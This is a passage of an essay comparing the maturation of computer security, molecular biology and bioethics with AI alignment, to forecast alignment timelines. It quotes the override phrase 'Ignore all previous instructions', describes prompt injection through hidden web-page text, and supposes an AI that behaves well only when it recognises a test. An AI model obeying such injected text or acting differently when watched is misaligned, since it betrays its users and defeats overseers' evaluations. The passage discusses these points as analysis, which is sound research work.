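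John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory attacked this definition in the mid-1980s with an imaginary system called System Z. Whenever anyone asks for a file, System Z moves every user and file to the lowest level of secrecy and then grants the request. Each state obeys the rules because no file is above anyone's clearance, yet everyone can read everything. Bell disputed the criticism. Herley and van Oorschot recount in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017) that some researchers took the model as a tool for exploring one possible meaning of security, while others thought it captured what everyone meant by the word.

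The standard also had practical problems. Evaluations were slow and expensive for manufacturers, according to Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015). Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes were explicitly meant for standalone computers, just as networks were spreading. The National Research Council concluded in *Computers at Risk* (1991) that the Orange Book was not a complete basis for security. The US government later replaced it with an international scheme. So the field kept growing for years with an official standard but no definition of success that most researchers shared.

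### Whether security is a science

In 2010 the US Defense Department asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, whether security could become a science. JASON's *Science of Cyber-Security* (2010) says that a science of security already exists but is underdeveloped, particularly in reporting experiments so that others can repeat them. The group found no laws of nature in the field like those of physics, since people build both the systems and the attacks. It also concluded that nobody can definitively measure how secure a working system is, because a measurement cannot include attacks that no one has thought of yet.

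Defences also weaken with age. The original Unix allowed about 2⁵³ different passwords, which seemed plenty in the 1970s. By 2010 one processor core could try about 2²⁵ guesses a second, so a thousand cores could test every password in about three days. JASON compared the field to medicine and agriculture, where diseases and pests keep coming back and success takes constant attention. The group thought security might be manageable but not solvable, and found no agreement that people were managing it well.

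Seven years later Herley and van Oorschot reviewed the research that governments had since funded under the name "science of security". They found no agreed account of what such a science would be, and no sign that this work followed scientific methods better than other security research. Their main complaint was that researchers confuse what can be proved about a mathematical model with whether a real system matches that model, which only observation can show. SSH, a widely used protocol for logging in to remote computers, had a proof of security when researchers published an attack on it in 2009. The proof had left out differences in how real servers report errors, which attackers could use to decrypt small pieces of text.

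The other complaint was that people rarely check whether security advice works. In the late 1970s two Unix developers recommended putting digits and special characters in passwords, assuming that users would then choose nearly random ones. Websites and governments enforced this rule for three decades, and hardly anyone tried to test it. When researchers finally measured real passwords, they found that the rule did not have the predicted effect.

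Some researchers argue that security is a special case because its adversaries adapt and its technology changes every year. Herley and van Oorschot are unconvinced, and point out that biologists also study opponents that evolve. This seems to answer the claim that a science of security is impossible, but it does less to explain how a field could become dependable while its opponents keep improving. After centuries of work, for example, medicine can manage influenza but not eliminate it.

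### Why claims of security are hard to test

Part of the difficulty is logical. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) starts from the fact that people can observe a break-in but cannot observe that a system will never suffer one. A single break-in at a system that uses a safeguard therefore disproves the claim that the safeguard is enough for security. Disproving the claim that the safeguard is necessary would require finding a secure system without it, and no observation can establish that a system is secure.

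Evidence can show that a safeguard is needed, but not that it is unnecessary. Herley reports using a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident. This doesn't refute the advice to use longer passwords, because the account could still be broken into.

A claim with a time limit avoids the problem. Researchers can test whether people who follow a piece of advice lose fewer accounts in a year than people who don't. Herley and van Oorschot agree that claims about outcomes are testable, though they found few such tests. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes another approach, in which people state a security claim precisely, look for counterexamples and revise the claim when they find one.

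As in computer security, a clean record in alignment is inconclusive. Developers can measure whether a training method reduces ordinary misbehaviour over some period, much as they could test password advice. This works poorly for rare, catastrophic failures, because the method depends on counting failures.

Nobody can observe security directly, so people judge the field's practice by different signs, one of which is whether losses stay tolerable. Hundreds of millions of people bank and shop online, and companies usually survive being hacked. The retailer TJX's share price soon recovered after one of the largest data breaches in history. By this test, ordinary practice has arguably been dependable for years.

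The other sign is whether systems withstand a determined attacker, and the record is poor. *Security Mindset* (2022), written by a practitioner with more than twenty years of experience attacking and defending software, guesses that only a few substantial programs could offer million-dollar rewards for flaws for a year without having to pay one. The Next Web reported that in October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, had to issue emergency fixes for two critical flaws. On December 1 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network was hardened but had no active defenders.

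### Why security lags behind cryptography

Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, predicted when he accepted the Turing Award in 2002 that non-cryptographic security would still be "a mess" ten years later. Cryptography, his own field, had a definition of success and a new encryption standard, AES. The two fields share people and adversaries, so the difference probably comes from what each has to protect.

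A cryptographer can specify what an attacker can do and then study a scheme that fits on a few pages, but a security engineer has to protect everything around the scheme, where one mistake may let an attacker in. Professional software contains about 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines of code, according to figures quoted by Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* At that rate, a program of 400,000 lines has between 6,000 and 20,000 bugs. NASA has reduced the number in a program of that size to about four, at a cost of $30 million a year. Proving software correct also takes a lot of work. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, and at the same rate ten million lines would take some 23,000, though AI systems that write proofs may since have reduced the work required.

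Old code also slows progress. In the programming languages C and C++, a carelessly written program can write past the end of the memory it has reserved and overwrite whatever is stored there. An attacker who controls what it writes can sometimes take over the machine. Morris used such a flaw in 1988, and Williams-King and colleagues report that memory errors still account for about 70% of vulnerabilities. Languages that prevent most of these errors have been in wide use since the 1990s, but an enormous amount of software is still in C and C++, so much of the delay is in adoption rather than research. JASON similarly found that sophisticated checking methods existed but had not become tools that ordinary developers could use, perhaps because too few customers would pay for them.

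Fixes may spread faster in alignment than in computer security, because a handful of companies train the most capable AI systems and replace their models every few months. If someone finds a training method that works, it could reach most users far sooner than memory-safe languages did.

Users can accidentally defeat good cryptography. In 1999 Alma Whitten and J. D. Tygar gave twelve people 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted email with PGP, a program whose encryption was sound. Only a third succeeded. Unlike cryptographers, security engineers have to consider users when they define success, and so do alignment researchers who want a system to do what its users intend.

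Engineers often add security after a system is in use. For example, the networks that make up the internet exchange announcements of which addresses they can reach, and the original protocol had no way to check them. A dishonest operator can announce a false route and divert other people's traffic. Cryptographic signatures would make this much harder, but they help only to the extent that independent operators around the world adopt them.

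### Alignment as a security problem

Williams-King and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, think developers are repeating this last mistake with AI. Companies first train a language model to predict text and then fine-tune it to refuse harmful requests, which amounts to adding safety late. The model also receives the developer's instructions and the user's text as one continuous input. An attacker can therefore write text that the model treats as an instruction, much as an attacker can get a C program to treat data as code. From September 2022 to July 2024, people could get OpenAI's models to drop a developer's instructions by typing "Ignore all previous instructions".

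Some people who compare AI alignment with computer security infer that attackers will keep winning until developers design safety into models from the start. The history of memory errors supports this inference, since decades of patches failed to stop the attacks and switching to memory-safe programming languages did. But those languages already existed, and nobody yet has an equivalent for AI. The comparison gives developers a reason to look for one but no estimate of how long the search will take.

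Another comparison applies more directly to systems with goals of their own. Security analysts run suspicious programs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer where they can do no harm. Some malicious programs check for signs of the simulation, such as an unusually small hard drive, and do nothing harmful if they find any. A capable AI system could likewise behave well whenever it recognised a test.

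*Security Mindset* is more pessimistic, concluding that securing software is probably orders of magnitude easier than alignment "and we haven't even succeeded at the former yet". The estimate rests on the practitioner's intuition, but the argument behind it is useful. One client's website let attackers plant code that would run in other visitors' browsers. The practitioner reported the flaw every year, and each time the client blocked the specific text used in the latest attack without fixing how the site displayed what users typed. The software industry needed many such failures before most people understood the proper fix, and alignment researchers may not get as many.

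The usual reply is that security engineers defend against outsiders they did not create and cannot inspect or control, whereas AI developers shape the system itself. Developers choose its training data and decide which behaviour to reward. They can copy it, examine its internal workings, run it through the same situation thousands of times and retrain it if they dislike the result. If training succeeds, the system contains no adversary. Some people add that machine learning is unusually tolerant of changes, since a developer can double the training data or swap out a component and the model will usually still work. This argument is weaker, because a model can work well while pursuing the wrong goal.

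The reply gives good reason to expect much of alignment to take less time than security has, but no estimate of how much less. It holds only if developers can tell whether training has succeeded. If a model has picked up unintended goals and can recognise a test, developers face the same problem as the analyst running malware in a virtual machine, though they have far better access to the program.

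The reply also does not cover attacks that reach a model from outside. An AI assistant that follows instructions a stranger has hidden in a web page is not doing what its user intends, however well its developers shaped its goals. This part of alignment is computer security, so that field's record of slow progress applies to it directly.

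## Molecular biology

Molecular biology is the study of how the molecules in living cells, above all DNA and proteins, make an organism work. Unlike cryptographers and security engineers, molecular biologists face no adversary. A forecaster might still compare their field with alignment because both began with a similar kind of ignorance. Biologists in the 1930s could watch traits pass from parents to offspring but didn't know what a gene consisted of, much as alignment researchers can watch what an AI system does but mostly can't explain how its internal workings produce that behaviour. Molecular biology took about 13, 44 or 85 years to mature, depending on where the forecaster starts and stops counting.

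### From a grant programme to edited genes

In 1933 the Rockefeller Foundation, an American philanthropy, decided to concentrate its science grants on applying physics and chemistry to living things. Warren Weaver, the mathematician who ran the programme, called this work "molecular biology" in 1938. He meant the use of delicate new techniques to examine ever smaller details of life processes, according to *"Molecular Biology"—Pleonasm or Denotation for a Discipline of Its Own?* (Greslehner, 2023). The term covered much more than genes, since the Rockefeller Archive Center lists photosynthesis, vitamins and radiation therapy among the subjects the programme paid for.

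In the same year, the physicist Max Delbrück began working on bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. *Waiting for the Paradox* (Stent, 1966) dates the "phage group" from 1940, when Delbrück met the biologists Alfred Hershey and Salvador Luria. Gunther Stent, who joined the group in 1948, describes its common goal as explaining how one phage inside a bacterium becomes about a hundred in half an hour.

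In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues reported that DNA could carry a hereditary trait from one strain of bacteria to another. Few biologists built on the result. In a later memoir, Stent explains that biologists thought of DNA as a monotonous molecule, the same in every species, and couldn't imagine how it could hold information. By 1952 chemists had shown that DNA's composition varies between species. That year Hershey and Martha Chase found that a phage injects its DNA into a bacterium and leaves its protein outside. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out DNA's double-helix structure in 1953.

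Biologists deciphered the first entry of the genetic code, which relates DNA to proteins, in 1961. They had the whole code by 1966, according to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*, although *The Molecular Revolution in Biology* (Olby, 1990) gives 1970. In late 1972, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford reported the first molecule made by joining DNA from different organisms (Lukiw, 2023, *A tribute to Dr. Paul Berg*). A year later, other researchers got bacteria to copy such recombinant DNA. US regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria in 1982. British regulators approved the first therapy based on CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, in 2023.

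| Event | Milestone it could mark | Years from the name (1938) | Years from the double helix (1953) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller initiative ends, 1951 | Self-sustaining field | 13 | – |
| Double helix, 1953 | Agreed standard of success | 15 | 0 |
| Genetic code complete, 1966 | Answer to the field's main question | 28 | 13 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1972–73 | Tools for changing genes | 34–35 | 19–20 |
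| Bacterial insulin, 1982 | Dependable practice | 44 | 29 |
| First CRISPR therapy, 2023 | Dependable practice in repairing patients' genes | 85 | 70 |

The date when molecular biology became a self-sustaining field is based on funding. Weaver reports in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1958* (1958) that the foundation granted $48.9 million for experimental biology between 1932 and the end of 1958. He explains that it had cut back in the United States because federal agencies now paid for so much biology. Other signs of a mature field came late or were still missing decades later. A publisher, rather than biologists, had the idea for the *Journal of Molecular Biology* in 1959, and Olby wrote in 1990 that the field still had no societies or international congresses of its own.

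The discovery of the double helix in 1953 brought biologists close to an agreed standard of success. After that, most of them accepted that explaining heredity meant showing how the order of units in DNA determines what a cell makes.

### Choosing between 13, 44 and 85 years

The 13-year figure runs from the discovery of the double helix to the completion of the genetic code, so it leaves out the previous 15 years of work. Applying it to alignment requires a discovery of similar importance as a starting point, and alignment researchers have not agreed on one. Biologists took 28 years to complete the code, counting from when the field was named. Adding 28 years to alignment's two candidate starting years, 2001 and 2016, gives 2029 or 2044.

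The 28 years cover only the time it took to reach an explanation. Nobody could treat a patient with a table of the genetic code. Similarly, a complete account of how a neural network works would not by itself make the network do what its users intend. Weaver had also promised more than explanation, and the programme described its research as "the dependable way to seek a solution of the cancer and polio problems".

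Insulin is therefore a better endpoint for a forecaster interested in dependable practice. Its date also fits what was happening in ordinary laboratories. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes that by the early 1980s biologists were racing to clone genes, with a popular laboratory manual to work from. A field has probably reached dependable practice when people can learn its methods from a manual. On this reading, alignment matures in 2045 or 2060.

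The 85-year figure is harder to defend. The CRISPR therapy treats sickle-cell disease, which Linus Pauling and colleagues traced to an abnormal protein in 1949, 74 years before the therapy's approval. But researchers only turned CRISPR into an editing tool in 2012, 11 years before the approval. Much of the 85 years was a wait for a tool that nobody was trying to build in 1938. For alignment, an 85-year span would end in 2086 or 2101, depending on the starting year.

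A stricter forecaster could say that molecular biology still hasn't finished. Peccoud (2016), in *Synthetic Biology*, called the engineering of organisms with DNA "still mostly very artisanal", 16 years after the first artificial gene circuits. Designers could specify what a network of genes should do, but they usually had to adjust it by trial and error until it did.

### Why the years after 1953 went so fast

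Watson and Crick could see from DNA's structure how it might copy itself. The molecule has two strands, each a chain of four kinds of unit called bases. Each kind of base pairs with only one kind on the other strand, so either strand is enough to rebuild its partner. If the strands separate and matching bases attach to each, the result is two copies of the original molecule.

This gave experimenters a precise prediction that every new DNA molecule would contain one old strand and one new one. Stent tried to confirm it with radioactive phages and failed. After hearing about the failure, Matthew Meselson devised a better method and carried it out with Franklin Stahl. They grew bacteria on a heavy form of nitrogen, moved them to ordinary nitrogen and measured the density of their DNA. After one generation, all of the DNA had a density halfway between heavy and light, as predicted.

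The structure also made the genetic code a problem of known size. Proteins are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid. Two bases per amino acid would allow only 4² = 16 combinations, which is too few, while three allow 4³ = 64. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added an artificial chain of one repeated base to an extract of bacterial cells, and the extract produced a protein of one repeated amino acid. That result filled in one entry in a table of 64, so researchers knew how many were left, whereas alignment researchers have no such table.

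Phages and bacteria also made the experiments quick. Olson (2017), in *A Behind-the-Scenes Story of Precision Medicine*, recalls that small teams, or even individuals, got answers in days, weeks or at most months. His later project, a map of the yeast genome, took ten years. He adds that when molecular biologists got stuck they changed their goals, and that "not much science actually works this way". The 13 years therefore measure how long it took to answer questions that biologists picked partly because they could answer them. Alignment researchers have less freedom to change their goals, since a developer who needs to know whether a system is deceiving people gains little from an answer to an easier question.

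Erwin Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* (1944) presented the gene as a problem worthy of physicists, and in 1945 Delbrück started a summer course on phages to recruit them. The phage group had gained only a few members in its first five years, but about fifty people came to its 1952 symposium. Stent thinks many physicists joined because they hoped to discover new laws of physics. Nobody found any, and Delbrück later denied that any member of the early group had believed they would. Greslehner reports that some historians regard the physicists' role as partly a founding myth. One suggests that the physicists' main contribution was their confidence that the problem could be solved.

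Delbrück's next project is a useful test of how much physicists and simple organisms could achieve on their own. In the 1950s he looked for an equivalent of the phage for studying perception. He tried a bacterium that reacts to light, found it unsuitable, and settled on a fungus that grows in response to light. Nearly all his recruits were physicists. About ten years later the group was still small, and one of its first members had gone back to insects, whose eyes turned out to be easier to study. The group had the same leader and much the same approach, but no equivalent of the double helix. So molecular biology's rapid progress after 1953 probably owed a lot to the luck that DNA has such an informative structure. It also owed something to government funding for biology, which rose sharply at about the same time.

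### Stent's verdict

By the 1960s several leading molecular biologists thought their field's work was nearly finished. According to *Francis Crick, cross-worlds influencer*, Sydney Brenner wrote in June 1963 to the director of the Cambridge laboratory where he and Crick worked that nearly all the "classical" problems had been solved or would be within a decade. In his 1966 essay Stent held that the phage group had reached its goal by 1961 and that only details remained. He declared the heroic period over in a 1968 article in *Science*, "That Was the Molecular Biology That Was", and in a book the next year he argued that progress in general was coming to an end. Dickerson and Delbrück published side-by-side reviews of the book. In Dickerson's summary, Stent thought the field had become "both respectable and dull". Acting on this view, Stent left the field in 1969 to retrain as a neurobiologist,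 working on leeches.

Genotopia's "Recombinant Gold" teaser calls the book's forecast one of the most spectacularly inaccurate in the history of modern science. Jonathan Beckwith isolated the first gene in 1969. Hamilton Smith found an enzyme that cuts DNA at a specific sequence in 1970, and Berg made his spliced molecule in 1972. Insulin made by bacteria reached patients 14 years after Stent's article.

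The criticism is fair when applied to Stent's forecast, but not to his account of what biologists had already done. Textbooks still teach what biologists worked out between 1953 and 1966 about how genes copy themselves and direct the making of proteins. Stent was wrong to treat everything else as detail. In an interview recorded in 1994 for Web of Stories, Brenner still thought they had been right that the problems were "solved in outline", but he added that routine work produces important problems that nobody foresees. By his count, people had believed at least ten times that the problem of DNA replication was solved.

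Insiders could forecast well when the question was narrow. In 1949 Delbrück told his laboratory that phage research would soon explain self-replication, and he was right. Insiders were much worse at judging whether the whole field was mature, perhaps because they judged it by the question that had attracted them. A forecaster who polled the phage group in 1968 might have concluded that molecular biology took 23 years to mature, from 1938 to 1961, whereas counting until the field had dependable practice gives 44 years.

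Some people now talk about alignment in similar terms. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says he quit an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current methods would be enough. He may be right about the problems he had in mind. Stent was largely right about his, but that did little to help him predict what the field would do next.

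### When biologists could judge their own risks

Biologists learned to splice DNA before they knew how dangerous it was. In 1971 Berg's group postponed an experiment that would have put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how such work could go ahead. They had very few measurements of the risk, so they agreed on stricter precautions for the experiments they guessed were more dangerous.

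They went on disagreeing afterwards. Distillations quotes Watson dismissing the earlier moratorium as "a silly emotional response", and describes Berg in 1977 as too busy with the controversy to do much research. Better evidence came in 1979, when US government scientists reported that *E. coli* carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus was far less infectious in mice than the virus itself.

Biologists could therefore begin to measure the risk of one well-defined kind of experiment 41 years after Weaver named the field, and 13 years after they completed the genetic code. Much of alignment research is an attempt to judge whether a system is dangerous, which is another reason to prefer the later finishing dates.

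### Model organisms, and an object that changes

Alignment researchers have borrowed the term "model organism" from biology, where it means a species, such as the fruit fly, that is easy to study and stands in for others. In alignment, it means an AI model that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave, for instance by deceiving its users, to see how the problem arises and whether a remedy works. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests alignment methods, told Transformer that such models provide "a testing ground for iteration".

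Biologists had good reason to expect results from bacteria to carry over to other organisms. *Between mice and sheep* recounts that the biologist Jacques Monod thought whatever held for *E. coli* would hold for elephants. This is nearly true of the genetic code, because all living things inherited it from a common ancestor. Bacteria can make human insulin because they read the code the way human cells do. But in 1977 biologists found that animal genes contain long interruptions. Animal cells remove these before making a protein, which bacteria generally cannot do.

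AI models are also trained with similar methods and on much of the same text, so some findings are likely to transfer between them, but this is a weaker reason to expect transfer than common descent. A model that researchers trained to deceive may work differently inside from one that learned to deceive on its own.

In a letter about a textbook he was finishing, Stent gave another reason for concentrating on *E. coli*. He wrote that it was the only organism about which one could tell a coherent story, and denied that it was a "model" for anything. Hundreds of people had studied the same bacterium and its phages for decades, and their results fitted together because the organisms stayed essentially the same. A phage in 1966 copied itself just as it had in 1940, so a sound experiment from 1940 still held.

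AI systems change while researchers study them. According to Transformer, leading researchers debated in 2019 whether AI could ever understand human values, when the dominant systems learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. Developers then switched to training on huge amounts of human writing, and the resulting models learned a good deal about human values. That change helped, but later ones may not. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, calls the current work "easy mode" because the models "aren't really superhuman yet". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects many methods to start failing once models are far beyond human ability.

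A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a field needs 13 years' worth of valid results to mature and produces one year's worth each year. If its object never changes, it takes 13 years. Now suppose that existing results stop applying at a steady rate d, so that after t years the valid stock is

(1 − e^(−dt)) / d.

At 5% a year the field takes 21 years to mature, and at 7% it takes 34. Above 1/13, or about 7.7%, the stock levels off before it reaches 13, so the field never matures.

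Nobody has measured how often alignment results stop holding for new models. Researchers can check many of them by repeating the experiments on a new model within days, which biologists could never do with a new species. The rate would probably stay low while developers keep the same basic training methods, and jump if they replaced those methods again.

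## Bioethics

Bioethics is the study of ethical questions in medicine and biology, such as when doctors may turn off a respirator or what they must tell people who take part in experiments. Bioethicists want to settle how people should behave, whereas molecular biologists wanted to find out how cells work. A forecaster who thinks alignment depends mainly on norms, codes and oversight bodies may therefore find bioethics the closer match. That choice is encouraging because bioethics became an established part of American medicine within about 25 years, though after 60 years its practitioners still disagree about many of its central questions.

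### From an exposé to a textbook

A useful starting point for bioethics is 1966, when Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, published an exposé of 22 studies in which researchers had endangered patients, often without properly explaining the risks. Counting from the first deliberate work on medical ethics would be less useful, because doctors have had codes of conduct since ancient Greece and the field would then date from antiquity, as cryptography would.

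New treatments were also raising questions that medical training didn't answer. Aulisio (2016), in *Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?*, describes a Seattle hospital that had 17 places for long-term dialysis in the early 1960s and far more patients who would die without it. A committee of mostly lay people chose among the patients, considering their income, marital status and "future potential". After the press reported this, critics called the committee the "God Committee".

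The Hastings Center, the first major institute for bioethics, opened in 1969, and the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University followed in 1971. In 1972 the press revealed that US government doctors had spent 40 years observing Black men with untreated syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, while deceiving them about the study. Congress set up a national commission on research ethics in 1974.

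The commission's Belmont Report and the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, both came out in 1979. Beauchamp was the report's main author and worked on both at the same time. The textbook organises medical ethics around four principles: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and justice.

The table's last two columns apply each interval to alignment.

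| Event | Milestone it could mark | Years from Beecher (1966) | Alignment, from 2001 | Alignment, from 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belmont Report and *Principles*, 1979 | Agreed standard of success, on paper | 13 | 2014 | 2029 |
| Accreditors require medical schools to teach ethics, 1985 | Self-sustaining field | 19 | 2020 | 2035 |
| Accreditors require hospitals to have an ethics procedure, 1992 | Dependable practice, judged by adoption | 26 | 2027 | 2042 |
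| Not yet reached, 2026 | Agreement on the central questions | more than 60 | after 2061 | after 2076 |

The 1985 date comes from *Time for a unified approach to medical ethics*, and the history of the field's funding supports it. Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Open Philanthropy, 2017) estimates that funders spent $10–20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. Muehlhauser chose the case partly because it resembled AI risk research as he saw it in 2016. He thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without philanthropists, though he is unsure. The Hastings Center's founders expected at most four or five staff, but it had 15 by the end of the 1970s. Its first president later recalled that none of its large foundation backers kept making regular bioethics grants after the 1980s. By then accreditors had given medical schools a reason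 to pay for the subject themselves.

### Checking the adoption figures

Muehlhauser takes two comparisons showing the spread of bioethics from *Before Bioethics* (2013), by the historian Robert Baker. Both make the spread look faster than it was, because the later surveys did not measure the same thing as the earlier ones. In 1972, none of the 94 US medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, and by 1984, according to Baker, 84% did. The figures for hospital ethics committees, which advise on hard cases such as withdrawing life support, are 4.3% of hospitals in 1983 and 60% in 1985.

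The 84% is the share of schools with some form of "human values" teaching in the first two years, according to *Bioethics Education*, an encyclopedia article, and not the share that required an ethics course. Surveys found separate required courses in medical ethics at 43 of 127 schools in 1989 and 46 of 125 in 2000, or a little over a third. Petrie-Flom Center's *Ethics Education in U.S. Medical Schools Curricula* (2022) reports that about 79% of schools offered a formal ethics course by 2002, which would be odd if 84% had already required one in 1984. By 2000 most schools taught the subject, but usually inside another required course.

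The hospital figures come from different surveys. *Hospital Ethics Committees* (Youngner, Jackson and colleagues, 1983) reports a telephone survey of 602 hospitals, conducted for a presidential commission. The survey counted only committees that could take part in decisions about individual patients before those decisions were final. Of the 400 hospitals with more than 200 beds, 17 had one, which gives the 4.3%. None of the 202 smaller hospitals did, so the researchers estimated that about 1% of all US hospitals had a committee.

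Heitman (1995) reports in *Institutional Ethics Committees* that the 60% comes from a survey by an association of patient representatives, whose own figure for 1983 was 26%. The association's surveys therefore show a rise from 26% to 60% in two years. Even that rise may be unreliable, because the number of non-teaching hospitals with a committee fell by almost 10% between the two surveys, perhaps because different hospitals replied. The long-run growth is not in doubt, since Aulisio reports that more than 90% of US hospitals had a committee by the late 1990s.

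### Why outsiders took over medical ethics

Baker attributes this growth to a gap left by American doctors. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association (AMA) let doctors interpret its ethical principles for themselves. When judges and legislators needed authoritative answers about respirators and experiments, organised medicine had none, so they turned to the theologians and philosophers who had begun to work on these questions full time.

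Many doctors resented this. At a Senate hearing in 1968, Christiaan Barnard, who had just performed the first human heart transplant, said that a commission including outsiders would be "an insult to your doctors". His former teacher Owen Wangensteen told the senators that he could not see how theologians, lawyers or philosophers could help.

The courts also created demand for ethicists. In 1975 Karen Quinlan, aged 21, fell into a permanent vegetative state, and her doctors refused her parents' request to take her off a respirator. The New Jersey Supreme Court sided with the parents in 1976 and said that the hospital's ethics committee should be consulted in such decisions. Heitman notes that the court wrongly assumed most hospitals already had one. New Jersey hospitals then began to set up committees. Seven of the 17 that Youngner and colleagues found were in that state, and five of those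 seven were set up because of the ruling, compared with one of the ten elsewhere.

Medical schools had a similar gap. None required an ethics course, so publishers had no market for ethics textbooks. When schools began to teach the subject, instructors used Beauchamp and Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, and students learned its four principles instead of the AMA's code.

Baker supports this account by comparing America with Europe, where the same new treatments arrived but medical associations had kept their authority over ethics. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated the practice of euthanasia directly with the legal authorities, and the British health service quietly limited dialysis to younger patients. Neither gave bioethicists an important role. The comparison is reasonable evidence that technology alone did not create the profession, although the countries differed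 in other ways, such as how they paid for health care.

The account includes less about why committees spread when they did. In 1983 the federal government issued rules that treated withholding care from severely disabled newborns as discrimination. Doctors' and hospitals' associations challenged the rules in court and proposed local ethics committees as an alternative to federal oversight. The AMA, which according to Baker had opposed such committees, was calling for voluntary ones by 1984. Fear of government interference therefore helps explain why hospitals hurried to set up committees, though the vacancy may still explain why philosophers became the experts.

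Alignment has no such vacancy. AI companies employ many of its leading researchers and write their own rules for how their models should behave, so they are more like Europe's medical associations than the AMA. They could also provide an expert if a court or legislature wanted one. Baker's explanation therefore gives little reason to expect independent experts to gain authority over alignment as quickly as bioethicists did over medical ethics.

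### Institutional and technical maturity

A field is institutionally mature when it has secure jobs, courses, committees and rules, and technically mature when its methods solve the problems it exists to solve. Bioethics became institutionally mature quickly, but in some hospitals its committees and consultation services handled few cases. The committees in the 1983 survey reviewed about one case a year on average. By 1999–2000, 95% of general hospitals offered ethics consultation or were starting to, yet the median service had handled three cases in the previous year, according to American Medical News (2008).

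It was also unclear whether the committees worked. Congress considered requiring them in 1990 but dropped the idea because they were new and nobody knew how effective they were. The accreditors went ahead regardless. Heitman found that some committee members were still unsure what their committee was for, and predicted that hospitals that set one up mainly to satisfy the accreditors would not have an active committee for some time.

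Medical schools also adopted the subject without agreeing on what to teach. All 59 schools in survey data from Persad, Elder and colleagues required some coursework in bioethics. But a 2005 literature search, described in *Time for a unified approach to medical ethics*, found no consensus on the content or quality of ethics teaching, or on how to monitor it.

Meanwhile, the field's theorists kept arguing about how to reach an answer. Beauchamp and Childress's principles include no rule for which takes priority when two conflict. Some critics, such as the philosopher K. Danner Clouser, object to starting from principles and prefer to reason from the details of particular cases. In 1985 a group of leading doctors and ethicists agreed on a basic curriculum of seven items, but only by leaving out abortion and access to health care. Like computer security's Orange Book, the *Principles* gave people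 a common vocabulary but did not settle what would count as success.

Hospitals can often carry on without settling an ethical question. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed that a patient whose brain has permanently stopped working is dead, even if a machine keeps the heart beating. Doctors widely accept this in practice, though scholars still dispute it. Deciding who deserved dialysis became much less urgent in the United States after 1972, when Congress agreed to pay for almost everyone who needed it. This ended the worst of the shortage but didn't settle how to choose between patients.

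Bioethics has also had successes. Doctors now learn how to obtain valid consent, and in 1990 the US Supreme Court recognised that competent patients have a right to refuse unwanted treatment. In this narrower area, ordinary practitioners do have methods they can apply. But courts and legislators enforced the answers, and could do so while philosophers still disagreed about the reasons.

A forecaster who applies the 19 or 26 years to alignment is therefore predicting when the field will have secure funding, standard courses and a committee in every company. That prediction could help a philanthropist decide how long to support the field. It is of very little use for estimating when developers will be able to rely on a training method, because a company can set up a safety committee long before anyone knows how to make its models safe.

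### Whether AI developers resemble doctors

The case for using bioethics anyway is that part of alignment is a dispute about norms. Someone has to decide what a system should do when its developer, its user and other people want different things, and no experiment can settle that. Policymakers have already borrowed from medicine. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 initiatives that had published ethical principles for AI, and reported that many had converged on a set close to the four principles of medical ethics. A European Commission expert group, for example, chose respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

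Mittelstadt doubts that these principles will work as well for AI as they did in medicine, for four reasons:

- **Aims and duties.** Doctors share the aim of helping the patient and have a professional duty to put the patient's interests first. Private AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and their companies answer to shareholders.
- **History.** Doctors have built up detailed standards over centuries, often in response to scandals. AI developers come from many disciplines with no common tradition of what a good developer does.
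- **Methods.** Hospitals have review committees and precedents that turn a principle into a decision about a case. Developers have no proven way to turn a word like "fairness" into a design requirement, and people who agree on the word may want incompatible things.
- **Accountability.** A doctor can lose their licence or face a malpractice suit. A software engineer expelled from a professional society can go on working.

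Evidence from other professions supports the last point. Mittelstadt cites a review finding that merely having a code of ethics makes no discernible difference to unethical behaviour. Codes have an effect only where organisations build them into their culture and enforce them. He suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems. The European Union has since passed a general law on AI, but it does not make developers a licensed profession.

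Baker's account weakens the argument about aims and history. American doctors had a common purpose, a national association and a written code dating from 1847, but they still neglected the new questions until outsiders took them up. Enforcement seems to have mattered more. Once accreditors required an ethics procedure, hospitals had to adopt one to keep their accreditation and their eligibility for federal Medicare payments for treating older patients. No accreditor has that power over AI companies. But the United States had more than 6,000 hospitals, while only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so a regulator with similar powers could probably change their practice faster.

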